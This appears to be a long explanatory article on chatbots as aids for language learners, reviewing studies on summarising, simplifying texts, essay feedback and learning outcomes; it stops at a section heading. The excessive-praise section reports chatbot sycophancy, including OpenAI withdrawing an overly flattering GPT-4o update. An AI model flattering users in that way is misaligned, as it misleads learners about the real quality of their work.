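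The human writers also condensed and reorganised the text more, while the models tended to follow the order of the source. Liu and colleagues note that models' mistakes are often subtle, such as a changed quantity, a reversed cause and effect, or events in the wrong order. These are hard for software to detect, and probably for a learner who hasn't read the original.

The differences in score are modest, and none of the human summaries came from L2 learners struggling with the text. A learner's own summary might well contain more misunderstandings than a chatbot's. The result matters more when a good human summary already exists. A search engine then has the advantage, because the learner can find that summary in seconds. Most scientific articles come with an abstract by their authors, and many novels and historical events have an encyclopaedia entry.

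Abstracts may be too hard for a learner to read, but a chatbot's summaries aren't always easier. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that extremely short summaries of scientific papers could be less readable than the abstracts. Fitting a whole study into one sentence usually takes long noun phrases and technical terms, so an intermediate learner may do better to ask for five simple sentences.

A chatbot's summary is good enough for deciding whether to read an article, or for getting a rough idea of it beforehand. It isn't a safe source for a number, a cause or a recommendation that the learner plans to repeat, so the learner should find the matching sentence in the original. A student who is assigned a summary has the same reason to write it before asking a chatbot as a student who is assigned a paraphrase.

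### Simplifying a text to a learner's level

Simplifying a text is, in principle, among the tasks best suited to a chatbot. A web search may find an easier article on the same subject, and some news sites publish simplified stories, but neither helps much when a learner has to read a particular page.

Simplifying a sentence doesn't have to change its meaning. A version of the survey sentence for an elementary learner could be: "We asked 200 students about their sleep. About 70 of them slept badly. These students often got lower marks. Maybe they were tired in class." *Maybe* keeps the doubt in a word that beginners know. In the medical tests by Belem and colleagues, four of the five models changed the level of certainty less often when simplifying a sentence for patients than when paraphrasing it.

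Rewriting a text for a particular level is harder. Teachers in many countries describe proficiency with the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. *Right at My Level* (2026) tested whether models could rewrite Wikipedia texts so that every word, apart from names, was at or below a given level. Texts were scored on how much of their vocabulary fitted. At A1 in English, the original texts scored 20.2%, the models averaged 42.6%, and even GPT-5.2 reached only 45.1%. Results were generally worse in other languages.

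This is a demanding test, because photosynthesis and the French Revolution are hard to explain with only the words a beginner knows. The rewritten texts were much easier than the originals, but a beginner who asks for "A1 English" should still expect plenty of unknown words.

Special training helps, at least by a looser standard. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to simplify Russian for learners at levels A1 to B1. It hit the target level 87% of the time while preserving the content. That figure isn't comparable with the 45% because it is based on the level of the whole text, and a text can count as A1 while containing some harder words.

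A learner may learn more from a simplified text that keeps some difficult words than from the easiest version. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) draws on the idea that people acquire a language from texts that they mostly understand but that go slightly beyond what they know. It describes a model trained to include vocabulary from the learner's target level instead of simply removing difficult words. It also mentions a mix of 95% familiar and 5% new vocabulary as a possible goal for future systems. A learner can try something similar by choosing five or ten words from the original for the chatbot to keep and explain underneath.

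A chatbot is clearly the better tool for simplifying texts. Learners should treat the level it names as approximate and check important details against the original. These tests measured only the texts, so they don't show how much of the language a learner picks up from reading them.

### What a learner loses by not reading the original

An L2 learner who reads only a summary gets the main points but misses most of the reading practice. The full article repeats its important words in different sentences and shows how the writer linked one idea to the next. A summary usually mentions each idea once, in the chatbot's style instead of the author's.

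No experiment here tested that loss directly, but Kreijkes and colleagues compared two ways of studying a text. In 2024, they gave pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England two history passages of about 385 words each, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. The pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage. With one passage, every pupil could ask a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 to define words, explain ideas or summarise. With the other, a randomly chosen half took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers gave everyone an unannounced test three days later and analysed the results of 344 pupils.

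| Average score | Chatbot | Notes | Chatbot (second group) | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Understanding (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Pupils scored higher on facts, understanding and free recall when they took notes than when they used the chatbot. Doing both brought a smaller gain over the chatbot alone in facts and understanding, and none in free recall. Pupils spent slightly longer on the text when they took notes, but the extra time didn't explain the difference.

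The pupils themselves had a different impression. In the first group, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred taking notes, and on average the group rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Those who liked it said it answered their questions and was easy to use. Some who preferred notes said the work was their own, or that writing things down helped them remember.

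This is much stronger evidence than the classroom study in Thailand, because the same pupils tried both methods and the researchers varied the order and the passages. But it doesn't show that the chatbot did harm, because no group simply read the passage. The chatbot could have helped a little, and notes more. Pupils also had the full text in every condition, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when a summary replaces the text.

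These pupils were also not typical L2 learners, since English was the first language of 72% of them and most of the others called themselves bilingual. Someone who doesn't know a quarter of the words in a passage might gain far more from a chatbot's explanations than these pupils did, and might find it much harder to take notes in English. A newer model would probably explain the passages better, but the advantage of taking notes may not depend much on how good the explanations are.

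Until somebody repeats the experiment with L2 learners, the safest plan is probably for learners to ask the chatbot about the words and sentences that make a passage impossible to follow, and to do the rest themselves. They could read the passage through and write three or four sentences about it from memory before asking the chatbot for a summary. They could then check the passage wherever the two summaries disagree.

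## How good is chatbot feedback on an essay?

Suppose an exam task asks candidates to discuss both sides of whether cities should ban cars from their centres. A learner writes this paragraph:

> Cities should ban cars from their centres. Cars are noisy and dirty. My city closed its centre to cars last year, and now it is more cleaner. Also many people like walking. So every city must do it.

The only clear grammar mistake is *more cleaner*. The paragraph would still be weak with that corrected, because an example from one city is little evidence about all cities, the sentence about walking doesn't lead to a point, and the other side of the question is missing. A learner who wants a better mark needs comments on the whole text as well as corrections.

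### What feedback can cover, and what form it can take

A reader can judge an essay on four levels:

- *Language* is grammar, vocabulary, spelling and register.
- *Organisation* is the order of the ideas and the links between them.
- *Argument* is whether the reasons and evidence support the conclusion.
- *Fit to the task* is whether the essay answers the question that was set.

Feedback also comes in several forms. A direct correction replaces *more cleaner* with *cleaner*. A hint, which researchers call *indirect feedback*, might underline the phrase and add "comparative", leaving the learner to correct it. A question such as "What would a shopkeeper say about the ban?" suits the missing side of the argument, because there is no single correct way to write it. A grade shows roughly how good the paragraph is but not how to improve it.

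Since a search engine can't comment on the learner's draft, the useful comparisons are with teachers, classmates and grammar checkers.

### Compared with teachers and classmates

On average, studies find no clear difference between AI and human feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled earlier results and put AI ahead by 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. That range includes a slight advantage for people and a fairly large one for AI, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal. Studies of language and writing gave a similar average, but their results varied widely, and nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance (I² = 95%).

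#### A test of whether they are equally good

Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, designed a trial that could show that chatbot and teacher feedback were equally effective. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.35 standard deviations, or about 3.7 points out of 100, would be too small to matter in teaching. They randomly assigned 312 undergraduates to receive comments from a teacher, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, or no real feedback, and analysed the results of the 287 who finished.

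After revision, the essays averaged 54.7 points with AI comments, 54.6 with the teacher's and 48.3 with neither. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between AI and teacher ran from −2.4 to 2.7 points, well inside the limit. Students who received the teacher's comments were somewhat more motivated, at 5.16 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.90.

The trial's revised essays scored about nine points lower than the first drafts, so feedback made the decline smaller but did not produce better essays. Liu and Shi suggest this was because students were tired, had slightly less time and earned no credit for quality. The participants also had native or near-native proficiency, so the result may not hold for L2 learners. Both sets of comments followed the same marking criteria and were about 300 words long, and a chatbot without those instructions might have given quite different advice.

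#### Three English classes in China

*Revising with Humans and AI* (Han and Wang, 2026), a less tightly controlled study of L2 learners, compared three first-year English classes at a Chinese university, with 109 students in all. Each student wrote and revised two stories. One class received the teacher's comments on both, another received GPT-4's, and the third received the teacher's on the first story and GPT-4's on the second. Both sources gave hints rather than corrections, so students couldn't copy a better version.

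The first revised stories averaged 84.6 in the GPT-4 class, 75.1 in the teacher's class and 78.0 in the mixed class. The last two classes had both received the teacher's comments, so the three-point gap between them gives some idea of how much classes differ for other reasons. The GPT-4 class led both by more than that. In the second round, both classes that received GPT-4's comments scored about half a standard deviation higher than the teacher's class.

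These scores came only from Pigaiwang, an automated marking service, which may give higher marks for tidier language more readily than for a better story. The teacher's class also did best on a new story at the end of the course, so better revisions did not show that students had become better writers.

#### Comments that students like less

Weidlich et al. (2025), in *Teacher peer or AI*, compared feedback from a teacher, classmates and a language model on university students' work. The teacher's feedback improved both scientific argumentation and formal quality the most, while the language model's feedback brought the smallest improvement overall. Yet students rated the teacher's comments as less fair and harder to accept, and were less willing to revise in response.

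Chatbots may do better on language than on reasoning, which would explain part of the disagreement. *AI-Generated Feedback in English Writing Instruction for Language Learners* (Karagoz, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that AI was strong on grammar, vocabulary and structure. But Liu and Shi's students wrote arguments, and the model still matched the teacher. Telling the model what to look for may matter more.

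#### The 2024 benchmark

Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared feedback from experienced educators and ChatGPT-3.5 on 200 essays by secondary-school students. According to Miller De Rutté and Correa's (2026) summary in *Evaluating GPT-generated feedback for beginning-level Spanish writing*, the educators did better on four of five qualities: clarity, accuracy, tone and focusing on what matters most. Steiss and colleagues still judged the chatbot's feedback to be of "relatively high quality", though it was less good at giving clear directions for weak essays and accurate comments on strong ones.

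The benchmark has two limitations. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports that the human readers sometimes marked particular sentences, whereas ChatGPT only wrote a note to the student. The raters could therefore have guessed which feedback was human. The researchers also didn't track whether students understood or used the comments, according to the American broadcaster KQED.

### Compared with grammar checkers

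Grammar checkers such as Grammarly mainly mark language errors, so comparing a chatbot with them covers only one of the four levels. *Testing the viability of ChatGPT as a companion in L2 writing* (2024) used 232 scripts from a Cambridge English exam, in which experts had marked the errors. ChatGPT's assessments of accuracy correlated strongly with human ratings and matched them more closely than Grammarly's did.

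A high correlation with human error counts shows that a tool can distinguish more accurate scripts from less accurate ones, but not that it finds the errors. A checker that found exactly one error in three in every script would correlate perfectly with the human counts and still miss two-thirds of the errors.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of prompt sophistication on ChatGPT's output for automated written corrective feedback*, found 334 errors in 30 short essays by intermediate learners in China, then compared Grammarly's paid version with ChatGPT-4 error by error. They gave ChatGPT a general request, a second that defined 15 types of error, and a third that added an example of each type.

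| Tool and request | Errors flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, general request | 35 | 94% | 10% |
| ChatGPT-4, with definitions | 112 | 98% | 33% |
| ChatGPT-4, with definitions and examples | 196 | 94% | 55% |
| Grammarly | 137 | 85% | 35% |

When given a general request, ChatGPT flagged about one error per essay, although the essays had eleven on average. A learner could easily have taken so few corrections as praise. With the most detailed request, ChatGPT found more errors than Grammarly but still missed 45% of them.

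With the detailed request, ChatGPT found 37 of 54 phrases that students had translated too literally from Chinese, whereas Grammarly found one. But Grammarly found more of the errors with articles and similar words (11 of 20, compared with ChatGPT's five) and with prepositions (all seven, compared with four). Grammarly also doesn't need a carefully written request, and its output is more consistent.

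The precision figures are flattering to both tools, because Luo and colleagues left out harmless overcorrections, which a learner would still have seen.

A broader analysis, *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better* (2026), combined 33 studies published up to the end of 2024 and found that automated feedback improved writing by 0.36 standard deviations. L2 learners seemed to benefit most. Grammarly and the Chinese service Pigai had statistically significant effects and ChatGPT did not. But the differences between types of tool weren't significant either, so the analysis gives no good evidence that ChatGPT is worse. It also doesn't cover any model released after 2024.

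### When a much better essay is a bad sign

Most of these studies measure feedback by how much an essay improves, which is misleading if the chatbot supplies the improvement. *Comparing individual vs. collaborative processing of ChatGPT-generated feedback* (Yan, 2024) shows this problem. Over seven weeks, 117 second-year students at a Chinese university wrote three essays and revised them with feedback from ChatGPT-3.5, all using the same prompt pattern. Yan randomly assigned them to work through the feedback alone, with classmates, with a teacher, or with both classmates and a teacher.

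Four raters who didn't know the groups marked every draft and final version out of 100. These are the averages for the third essay:

| How students worked through the feedback | Draft | Final version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.4 | 90.2 | 28.7 |
| With classmates | 68.1 | 80.3 | 12.2 |
| With a teacher | 69.4 | 81.0 | 11.6 |
| With both | 71.3 | 83.8 | 12.5 |

Students who worked alone had the weakest drafts and the best final essays. They gained 20 points between draft and final version on the first essay and almost 29 on the third, while their draft scores stayed at about 61. Yan calls such gains unrealistic and says students may have used ChatGPT's output blindly. The experiment didn't record how much text they copied, but a rise of almost 29 points within a week is hard to explain in any other way.

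The other groups used the same chatbot, but their essays improved less than half as much. Teachers showed students how to ask for clarification, check doubtful comments and decide which to use. Classmates discussed the comments, mostly in threads beside the shared document. These students probably rejected or adapted more of the suggestions, so it is easier to believe that their smaller gains were their own work.

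The groups' average first-draft scores, before any feedback, ranged from 58.8 to 66.2. These differences can't explain the pattern in the gains, because the two groups with the lowest averages improved by different amounts on that essay. The group that worked alone gained 20.0 points, and the group with a teacher gained 13.1.

This objection applies less to Han and Wang's result because GPT-4 gave only hints. An ordinary chatbot often offers a rewritten paragraph along with its comments, and the learner has to decide not to use the rewrite.

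### Where chatbot feedback goes wrong

#### Generic advice

Feedback such as "Add more examples and use linking words" would fit almost any student essay. It could even harm the paragraph about cars, because adding another *also* would not make the sentence about walking relevant.

Miller De Rutté and Correa found vague comments in feedback on very simple texts. They used ChatGPT-3.5, then a customised version they built called Belinda, to comment on ten-sentence descriptions of a mural by beginners in Spanish. ChatGPT sometimes called a sentence "mostly correct" without identifying what was wrong. They also cite a 2023 study by Yoon and colleagues, which examined ChatGPT's feedback on how well essays held together. Its scores agreed well with human raters' scores, but its comments weren't good enough for students to make meaningful revisions.

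A learner can check whether a chatbot's comment is specific to their essay by asking if it would also make sense on a classmate's. If it would, the learner can ask the chatbot which sentence the comment refers to.

#### Too many comments, with no order of importance

Even accurate feedback can be too much. The essays in Luo and colleagues' study were only 150 to 200 words long, but a complete list of errors would have had about eleven entries before any comment on organisation or argument. Han and Wang limited GPT-4 to about 30 words on each aspect because learners who receive comprehensive AI feedback have to work out by themselves which problems matter.

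More feedback doesn't always lead to more revision. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* reports a randomised experiment with 70 graduate students, and its title sums up the result. Models were also weak at prioritising feedback in the 2024 benchmark, and the L2-Bench researchers still saw them correct every minor error in 2026. The problem has therefore persisted through several generations of models, although asking for only two or three comments should reduce it.

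#### Excessive praise

Chatbots have a reputation for flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Training on people's ratings may be one cause, because people may rate a pleasant answer more highly than an accurate one.

The evidence from language classes is more mixed. Belinda gave beginners too little encouragement and struggled to balance it with correction. In the 2024 benchmark, the researchers told ChatGPT to be friendly and encouraging, but the raters still preferred the human tone. The amount of praise seems to depend heavily on the model and the instructions, so it is a poor guide to the essay's quality.

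A chatbot asked for harsh criticism will probably find fault even with a good essay. Learners can get more useful feedback by asking which criterion the essay meets least well and which words show it. Specific praise, such as "You give a real example from your own city", can also be useful because it shows the learner what to keep, unlike "Great work!"

#### Different scores for the same essay

A chatbot's output is partly random, so a learner may get 6.5 for an essay in one chat and 7 for the same essay in another. Belinda's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters, and Miller De Rutté and Correa found inconsistencies even between identical versions.

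People's scores vary too, and a standard formula estimates by how much:

standard error = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

Here *s* is the spread of scores across essays (the standard deviation) and *r* is the reliability of the marking, from 0 to 1. In Liu and Shi's trial, two trained raters marked each essay, with a spread of 12.26 points and a reliability of 0.82, which gives a standard error of about 5.2 points out of 100. If errors follow a bell curve, roughly one mark in three would be wrong by more than that. A rise in a chatbot's score from 68 to 71 after revision is therefore very weak evidence that the essay improved.

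Averaging four scores from separate chats roughly halves the random error of a single score, but if the model consistently scores too high, the average will be too high by the same amount. Burkert and colleagues found that models released up to June 2026 still varied between runs on yes-or-no grammar questions, so essay scores probably still vary too.

#### Comments that don't match the text

Some of ChatGPT-3.5's comments told beginners in Spanish to change the tense or vocabulary of sentences that were already correct. When one student wrote *La pictura es una ilistztión traditional* ("The picture is a traditional illustration"), the chatbot asked the student to consider the "spelling and meaning" of *ilustración* and *tradicional*. This gave away both spellings, although the researchers had asked for hints, and the question about meaning had no clear purpose. The chatbot also missed *pictura*,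 which should be *pintura*.

Miller De Rutté and Correa didn't count how often this happened, but they considered the feedback too risky to show to the students. Beginners would struggle to recognise and reject a wrong comment. Newer models detect ordinary grammar errors well, so they should make fewer such mistakes on simple sentences. Comments on content are harder to check in bulk, so it is less clear how much they have improved. Asking the chatbot to quote the words each comment refers to makes it easier to see when the comment doesn't match the essay.

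#### Feedback that changes with the description of the writer

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) examines whether language models adapt their comments to the writer's level of performance and stage of drafting, as good teachers do. Han and Wang told GPT-4 that the writers were first-year university students in China, which is useful for choosing simple words.

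The same information can also lead the model to stereotype the writer. If a prompt describes the writer as a learner of English, the model may comment more on grammar and less on the argument, even when the argument is the weaker part. It may also praise work that it would otherwise criticise. Researchers can test for this by submitting one essay under several descriptions and comparing the comments. Existing studies don't yet give a reliable estimate of how often this bias affects L2 learners who use current chatbots.

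A learner can run a small version of the test by submitting the same essay in two chats, one that includes their nationality and first language and one that gives only their level and the task. A single difference might be due to chance, so they would need to repeat the comparison a few times. For most requests, giving the level and the task is enough.

### The case for using a chatbot anyway

Many learners have no teacher who can comment on every draft. A university English teacher in China normally has 60 to 80 students, according to *Chinese university EFL learners’ essay revision and perceptions of the feedback*. The human readers in the 2024 benchmark took 20 to 25 minutes per essay. At that rate, the teacher would need between 20 and 33 hours to comment on one essay from each student. Hyland (2025), in *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, describes fatigue and burn-out as common among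 teachers under pressure to give more feedback and make it more personal.

The shortage also reduces how much students write. Steve Graham, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, told The Hechinger Report that American teachers assign too little writing, often because they feel they have no time to respond to it. A chatbot that comments between drafts could let them assign more writing, even if its comments are not as good as the teachers' own.

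A learner who gets feedback in seconds can revise while the ideas are still fresh, then submit a third or fourth draft without feeling that they are wasting somebody's time. Liu and Shi's instructor wrote feedback over five days, whereas the model produced its comments on the day of the first draft. Learners can also ask the chatbot what a comment means, in their own language if necessary. Han and Wang's students couldn't, because they received GPT-4's comments in a Word document.

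Without a chatbot, someone studying alone would often get no feedback at all. The evidence suggests that chatbot feedback is better than none, since AI comments in Liu and Shi's trial led to gains 0.6 standard deviations larger than simply rereading the draft did. However, ChatGPT is restricted in China. Yan had to work around the restrictions, as did Han and Wang, and learners there are more likely to use a local chatbot such as Kimi.

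### How the request changes the feedback

A learner might paste in the paragraph about cars and write only "Can you improve this?" This asks for a rewrite, so the chatbot may return something like "Cities should ban cars from their centres because traffic causes noise and pollution. Since my own city did so last year, it has become noticeably cleaner." It may add that the paragraph makes a strong point and could use more examples. The English is better, but the essay still ignores one side of the question, and the learner hasn't had to think about why.

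A more specific request might be:

> I am an intermediate learner of English. My task is to discuss both sides of banning cars from city centres. The marking criteria are below. Choose the two problems that would lose me the most marks. Quote the words that show each problem and ask me a question about it. Then give a hint for each definite grammar mistake. Don't rewrite anything.

The reply should now be closer to a teacher's. The chatbot might quote "every city must do it" and ask whether one city is enough evidence, then ask who would lose something if the cars were removed. For *more cleaner*, it might ask how many words it takes to form this comparative. The learner can answer all three questions and write the next draft alone.

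Each part of the request addresses a different weakness. The task and criteria direct the chatbot's attention beyond grammar, the limit of two makes it choose, and the quotation ties each comment to the text. Many exam boards publish their criteria, so the learner can find them with a search engine. Yan's students made similar requests, combining what they wanted with the rating criteria and the essay, and asked again if the first answer wasn't good enough.

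Requests can also be much shorter. In *Examining the Effects of Structured ChatGPT Use on First-Year ESL Writing Development*, Massoud, Zhang and McQuilling (2026) had Japanese students at elementary and intermediate level ask questions such as "How can I link my ideas in this paragraph?" The students weren't allowed to paste ChatGPT's text into their drafts.

The wording of a request matters to researchers as well as learners. In a forum discussion of *Comparing the effects of ChatGPT and automated writing evaluation on students’ writing*, a study posted by Bury, the English teacher John Kuti noticed that a student in one screenshot had only asked for the mistakes in a paragraph to be corrected, and he wouldn't call the result feedback.

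A longer request doesn't always produce better feedback. Luo and colleagues' definitions and examples helped ChatGPT-4 find more than five times as many errors, but Yoon and colleagues found that adding sample essays did not improve comments on how well a text held together. An example of a particular error shows the model what to look for, while a whole essay doesn't show which of its features matter. A learner who keeps making the same mistake can therefore include one corrected example in the request and ask the chatbot to look for similar mistakes.

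## Does better work with a chatbot mean more learning?

In Yan's experiment, the students who worked through ChatGPT's feedback alone handed in the best final essays, but their first drafts did not improve over the seven weeks. Whether this is typical depends on what people must do to learn language, and on how much of that they still do when a chatbot gives them the result.

### What a finished correction can skip

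Suppose a learner writes "Yesterday I have met my teacher" and a chatbot changes *have met* to *met*. To correct the sentence without help, the learner would have to notice the mistake, try to fix it and recall the form *met*. There is reason to think each of these steps builds knowledge.

Two of the reasons come from theories reviewed in *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* (2026). According to Schmidt's *noticing hypothesis*, learners must become aware of a form before they can acquire it. Here, they would have to notice that English uses the simple past with a finished time such as *yesterday*. According to Swain's *output hypothesis*, learners need to produce a structure themselves to learn it well.

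Recalling *met* unaided is what the psychologist Robert Bjork calls a *desirable difficulty*, a challenge that improves retention. Susanto, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?*, apply this idea to chatbots and warn that learners who let the tool do the mental work may process the language less deeply.

A learner who copies the corrected sentence and moves on can skip all three steps.

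### Why a ready correction may still teach

A learner who believes that "Yesterday I have met my teacher" is good English has no reason to look for a mistake. The chatbot's correction makes them notice it while they still remember what they wanted to say. Research reviewed in *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* suggests that learners notice explicit corrections more easily than subtle ones, and that correcting a few specific features can bring lasting gains in accuracy. Most of this research concerns human teachers. Some linguists, including Krashen and Truscott, doubt that learners need correction at all if they meet enough good examples.

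Chatbots also make practice easier to get. Someone who writes one essay a month for a teacher could chat in English every evening, with a new chance to use *met*, *saw* and *went* each time. Some of the effort a chatbot saves also doesn't help people learn. A learner who spends twenty minutes on grammar sites that don't cover their mistake learns little from the search.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how learners respond to corrections. A correction can prompt a learner to think or make thinking unnecessary, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which happens more often.

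### Seven experiments on summaries and links

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, predicted that people would gain shallower knowledge from a language model's summary than from web links, even if both contained the same core facts. They reasoned that a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources. They tested this in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of these, people learned about a topic with a randomly assigned tool and then wrote advice for a friend.

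*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden. ChatGPT might have given its users less varied information, so the second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed that difference. Everyone typed one query and received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment, about healthier lifestyles, compared Google's ordinary links with its AI Overviews. In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

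In another experiment, adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't solve the problem, probably because few participants used them. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any link.

#### What "shallower" means

Melumad and Yun found that people who had used summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer concrete facts and varied less from person to person. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found it less informative and less helpful, and were less inclined to follow it, as Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*.

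The readers' ratings and the analysis of the texts provide evidence beyond how people felt, but they don't show what anyone remembered a week later. New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025) says that users of AI summaries "retained less", though advice written soon after reading is weak evidence of retention.

The large number of participants makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean that the effects were large. The rule of thumb for group sizes can be rearranged to give the smallest difference, *d*, that an experiment with *n* people per group is likely to detect:

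d = 4s / √n

If the 1,104 people in the first experiment were split into two groups of 552, the effect size *d* is about 0.17 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

### Why gardening may be a poor guide to grammar

Good gardening advice covers soil, sunlight, watering and pests, and two people can give equally good advice with little overlap. Length, variety and originality are therefore reasonable signs of how much someone has understood about gardening, but poor signs of grammatical knowledge. Mastering the simple past means producing forms like *met* quickly and correctly, and an original form has no advantage.

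Searching for a grammar rule is also harder than searching for facts about tomatoes. Some learners might never find the rule, which would cancel any benefit from the extra effort. Motivation may differ too. Hedrih points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. A learner with an upcoming exam, however, has a reason to remember the rule.

The finding about links seems more likely to apply to language learning. A learner who has just read a clear explanation from a chatbot has little reason to open the grammar page linked below it.

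#### An experiment that found no difference

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, also expected chatbot users to learn less. They randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and to one of four debated topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Before and after using the tool, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own opinion. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 4. Neither measure differed significantly between the two groups.

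This experiment was smaller, with about 97 people per group, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. Most people also already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so they had less to learn from either tool. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that chatbots always make learning shallower. The chatbot users in this experiment spent more time with their tool than the search users did, while those in Melumad and Yun's experiments spent less. If learning depends on effort, this might explain part of the disagreement.

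*Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) is a third comparison, in which 92 university students learned concepts from books, the web and ChatGPT. The first version reported that students understood key concepts well with ChatGPT but retained them less well than with books. It also reported that academically stronger students learned more whichever tool they used. The abstract of a December 2025 revision reports no long-term disadvantage for chatbots, so the earlier retention result is weak support for either side.

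### Better practice, worse exams

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that students can produce better work with generative AI and then do worse in an exam taken without it. The clearest experimental evidence of this comes from a study of school mathematics, not language, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

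Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey took part. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group used a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of answers and had information from teachers about common mistakes. The third group had only books and notes.

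| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, which helped them finish the exercise but left them less prepared for the exam. The hints seem to have prevented this harm. But even students given hints did much better in practice without doing better on the exam, so practice scores are a poor measure of learning with either version.

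Mathematics is more like grammar than gardening is, because both require students to apply rules to new cases. But learners also pick up language by reading it, so even copying a correction exposes them to some good English. The exam also came straight after practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about retention.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar result among undergraduates. Those who used ChatGPT said they felt more mentally engaged than before, but they did worse on a test than a control group that used traditional study methods.

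Broader reviews are more favourable. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses from 2025 linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge, although no long-term studies exist yet. These averages are consistent with the Turkish experiment because they combine many ways of using a chatbot, and the experiment shows that two versions of the same tool can have quite different effects on exam results.

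### What happened in language classes

Four studies of English learners address this question more directly. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (Myung, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a writing chatbot in a Korean middle school. *Bringing Cinderella into spotlight* (Zhou and Du Preez, 2025) used a chatbot to teach grammar for academic writing. *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* compared immediate and delayed correction, and Susanto and colleagues compared students who had used older models with those who had used newer ones.

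| Study | Learners analysed | Group without a chatbot? | Test without the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myung and colleagues | 133 | No | Yes, 2–3 weeks later |
| *Personalized language learning with an LLM chatbot* | 54 | No | Yes, after the last session |
| Zhou and Du Preez | 20 | No | Essay test, separate from the chatbot sessions |
| Susanto and colleagues | 90 | No | No |

None of the four studies had a group that did the same work unaided, so they cannot show whether learners gained more or less than they would have without a chatbot. They are more useful for understanding how learners used the help.

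#### WriteAid in a Korean school

Myung and colleagues developed WriteAid with a teacher and introduced it in six eighth-grade classes in 2024. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo in spring and GPT-4o mini in autumn. Pupils could type in Korean, English or a mixture to build a sentence, ask about a word or check their grammar. At the teacher's request, WriteAid guided them step by step instead of giving the answer. For instance, if a pupil's sentence lacked a subject, it might tell them to add one before *would like to*.

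In autumn, pupils built 632 sentences with WriteAid's help. They used 309 of them word for word in their final essays, and 82.3% of those were grammatical, according to a check by GPT-4o. WriteAid didn't always help. The teacher had asked for a sentence with an object relative pronoun, as in "a place *that* I like". When one pupil asked WriteAid to fit one into "I want to introduce Poeun art hole", it suggested "I want to introduce a place that is Poeun art hole". This is clumsy, doesn't correct *hole* to *hall*, and doesn't meet the requirement, because *that* is the subject of *is*.

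Two to three weeks later, pupils wrote about the same topic without WriteAid or the teacher's help. The researchers divided them into three groups by their scores on this test. The highest-scoring group correctly reused 65.8% of the sentences they had built with WriteAid, the middle group 37.8% and the lowest group 14.0%. Yet 86.2% of the sentences the lowest group wrote with WriteAid had been grammatical. Writing a grammatical sentence with WriteAid therefore did not mean that these pupils could later write it alone.

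The differences between the groups are partly a result of the method, because pupils who reproduced correct sentences earned higher scores and so were more likely to be in the top group. The percentages also measure memory for particular sentences. A pupil could have learned to use a relative pronoun but forgotten all the sentences, or could remember them perfectly without understanding the grammar.

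The chat records suggest why some pupils may have learned little. Myung and colleagues examined the messages of 15 pupils, five from each group. The strongest often asked for single words or checked whether something was right, while the weakest more often asked for whole or partial sentences. Pupils in the two lower groups expressed confusion or annoyance about three times as often as those in the top group. Many repeatedly answered hints with "I don't know".

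WriteAid answered the simple questions, so the teacher had more time to walk around the room. But quieter pupils asked the teacher even less than before, and it became harder to see which points the class was struggling with.

#### Correction during or after a conversation

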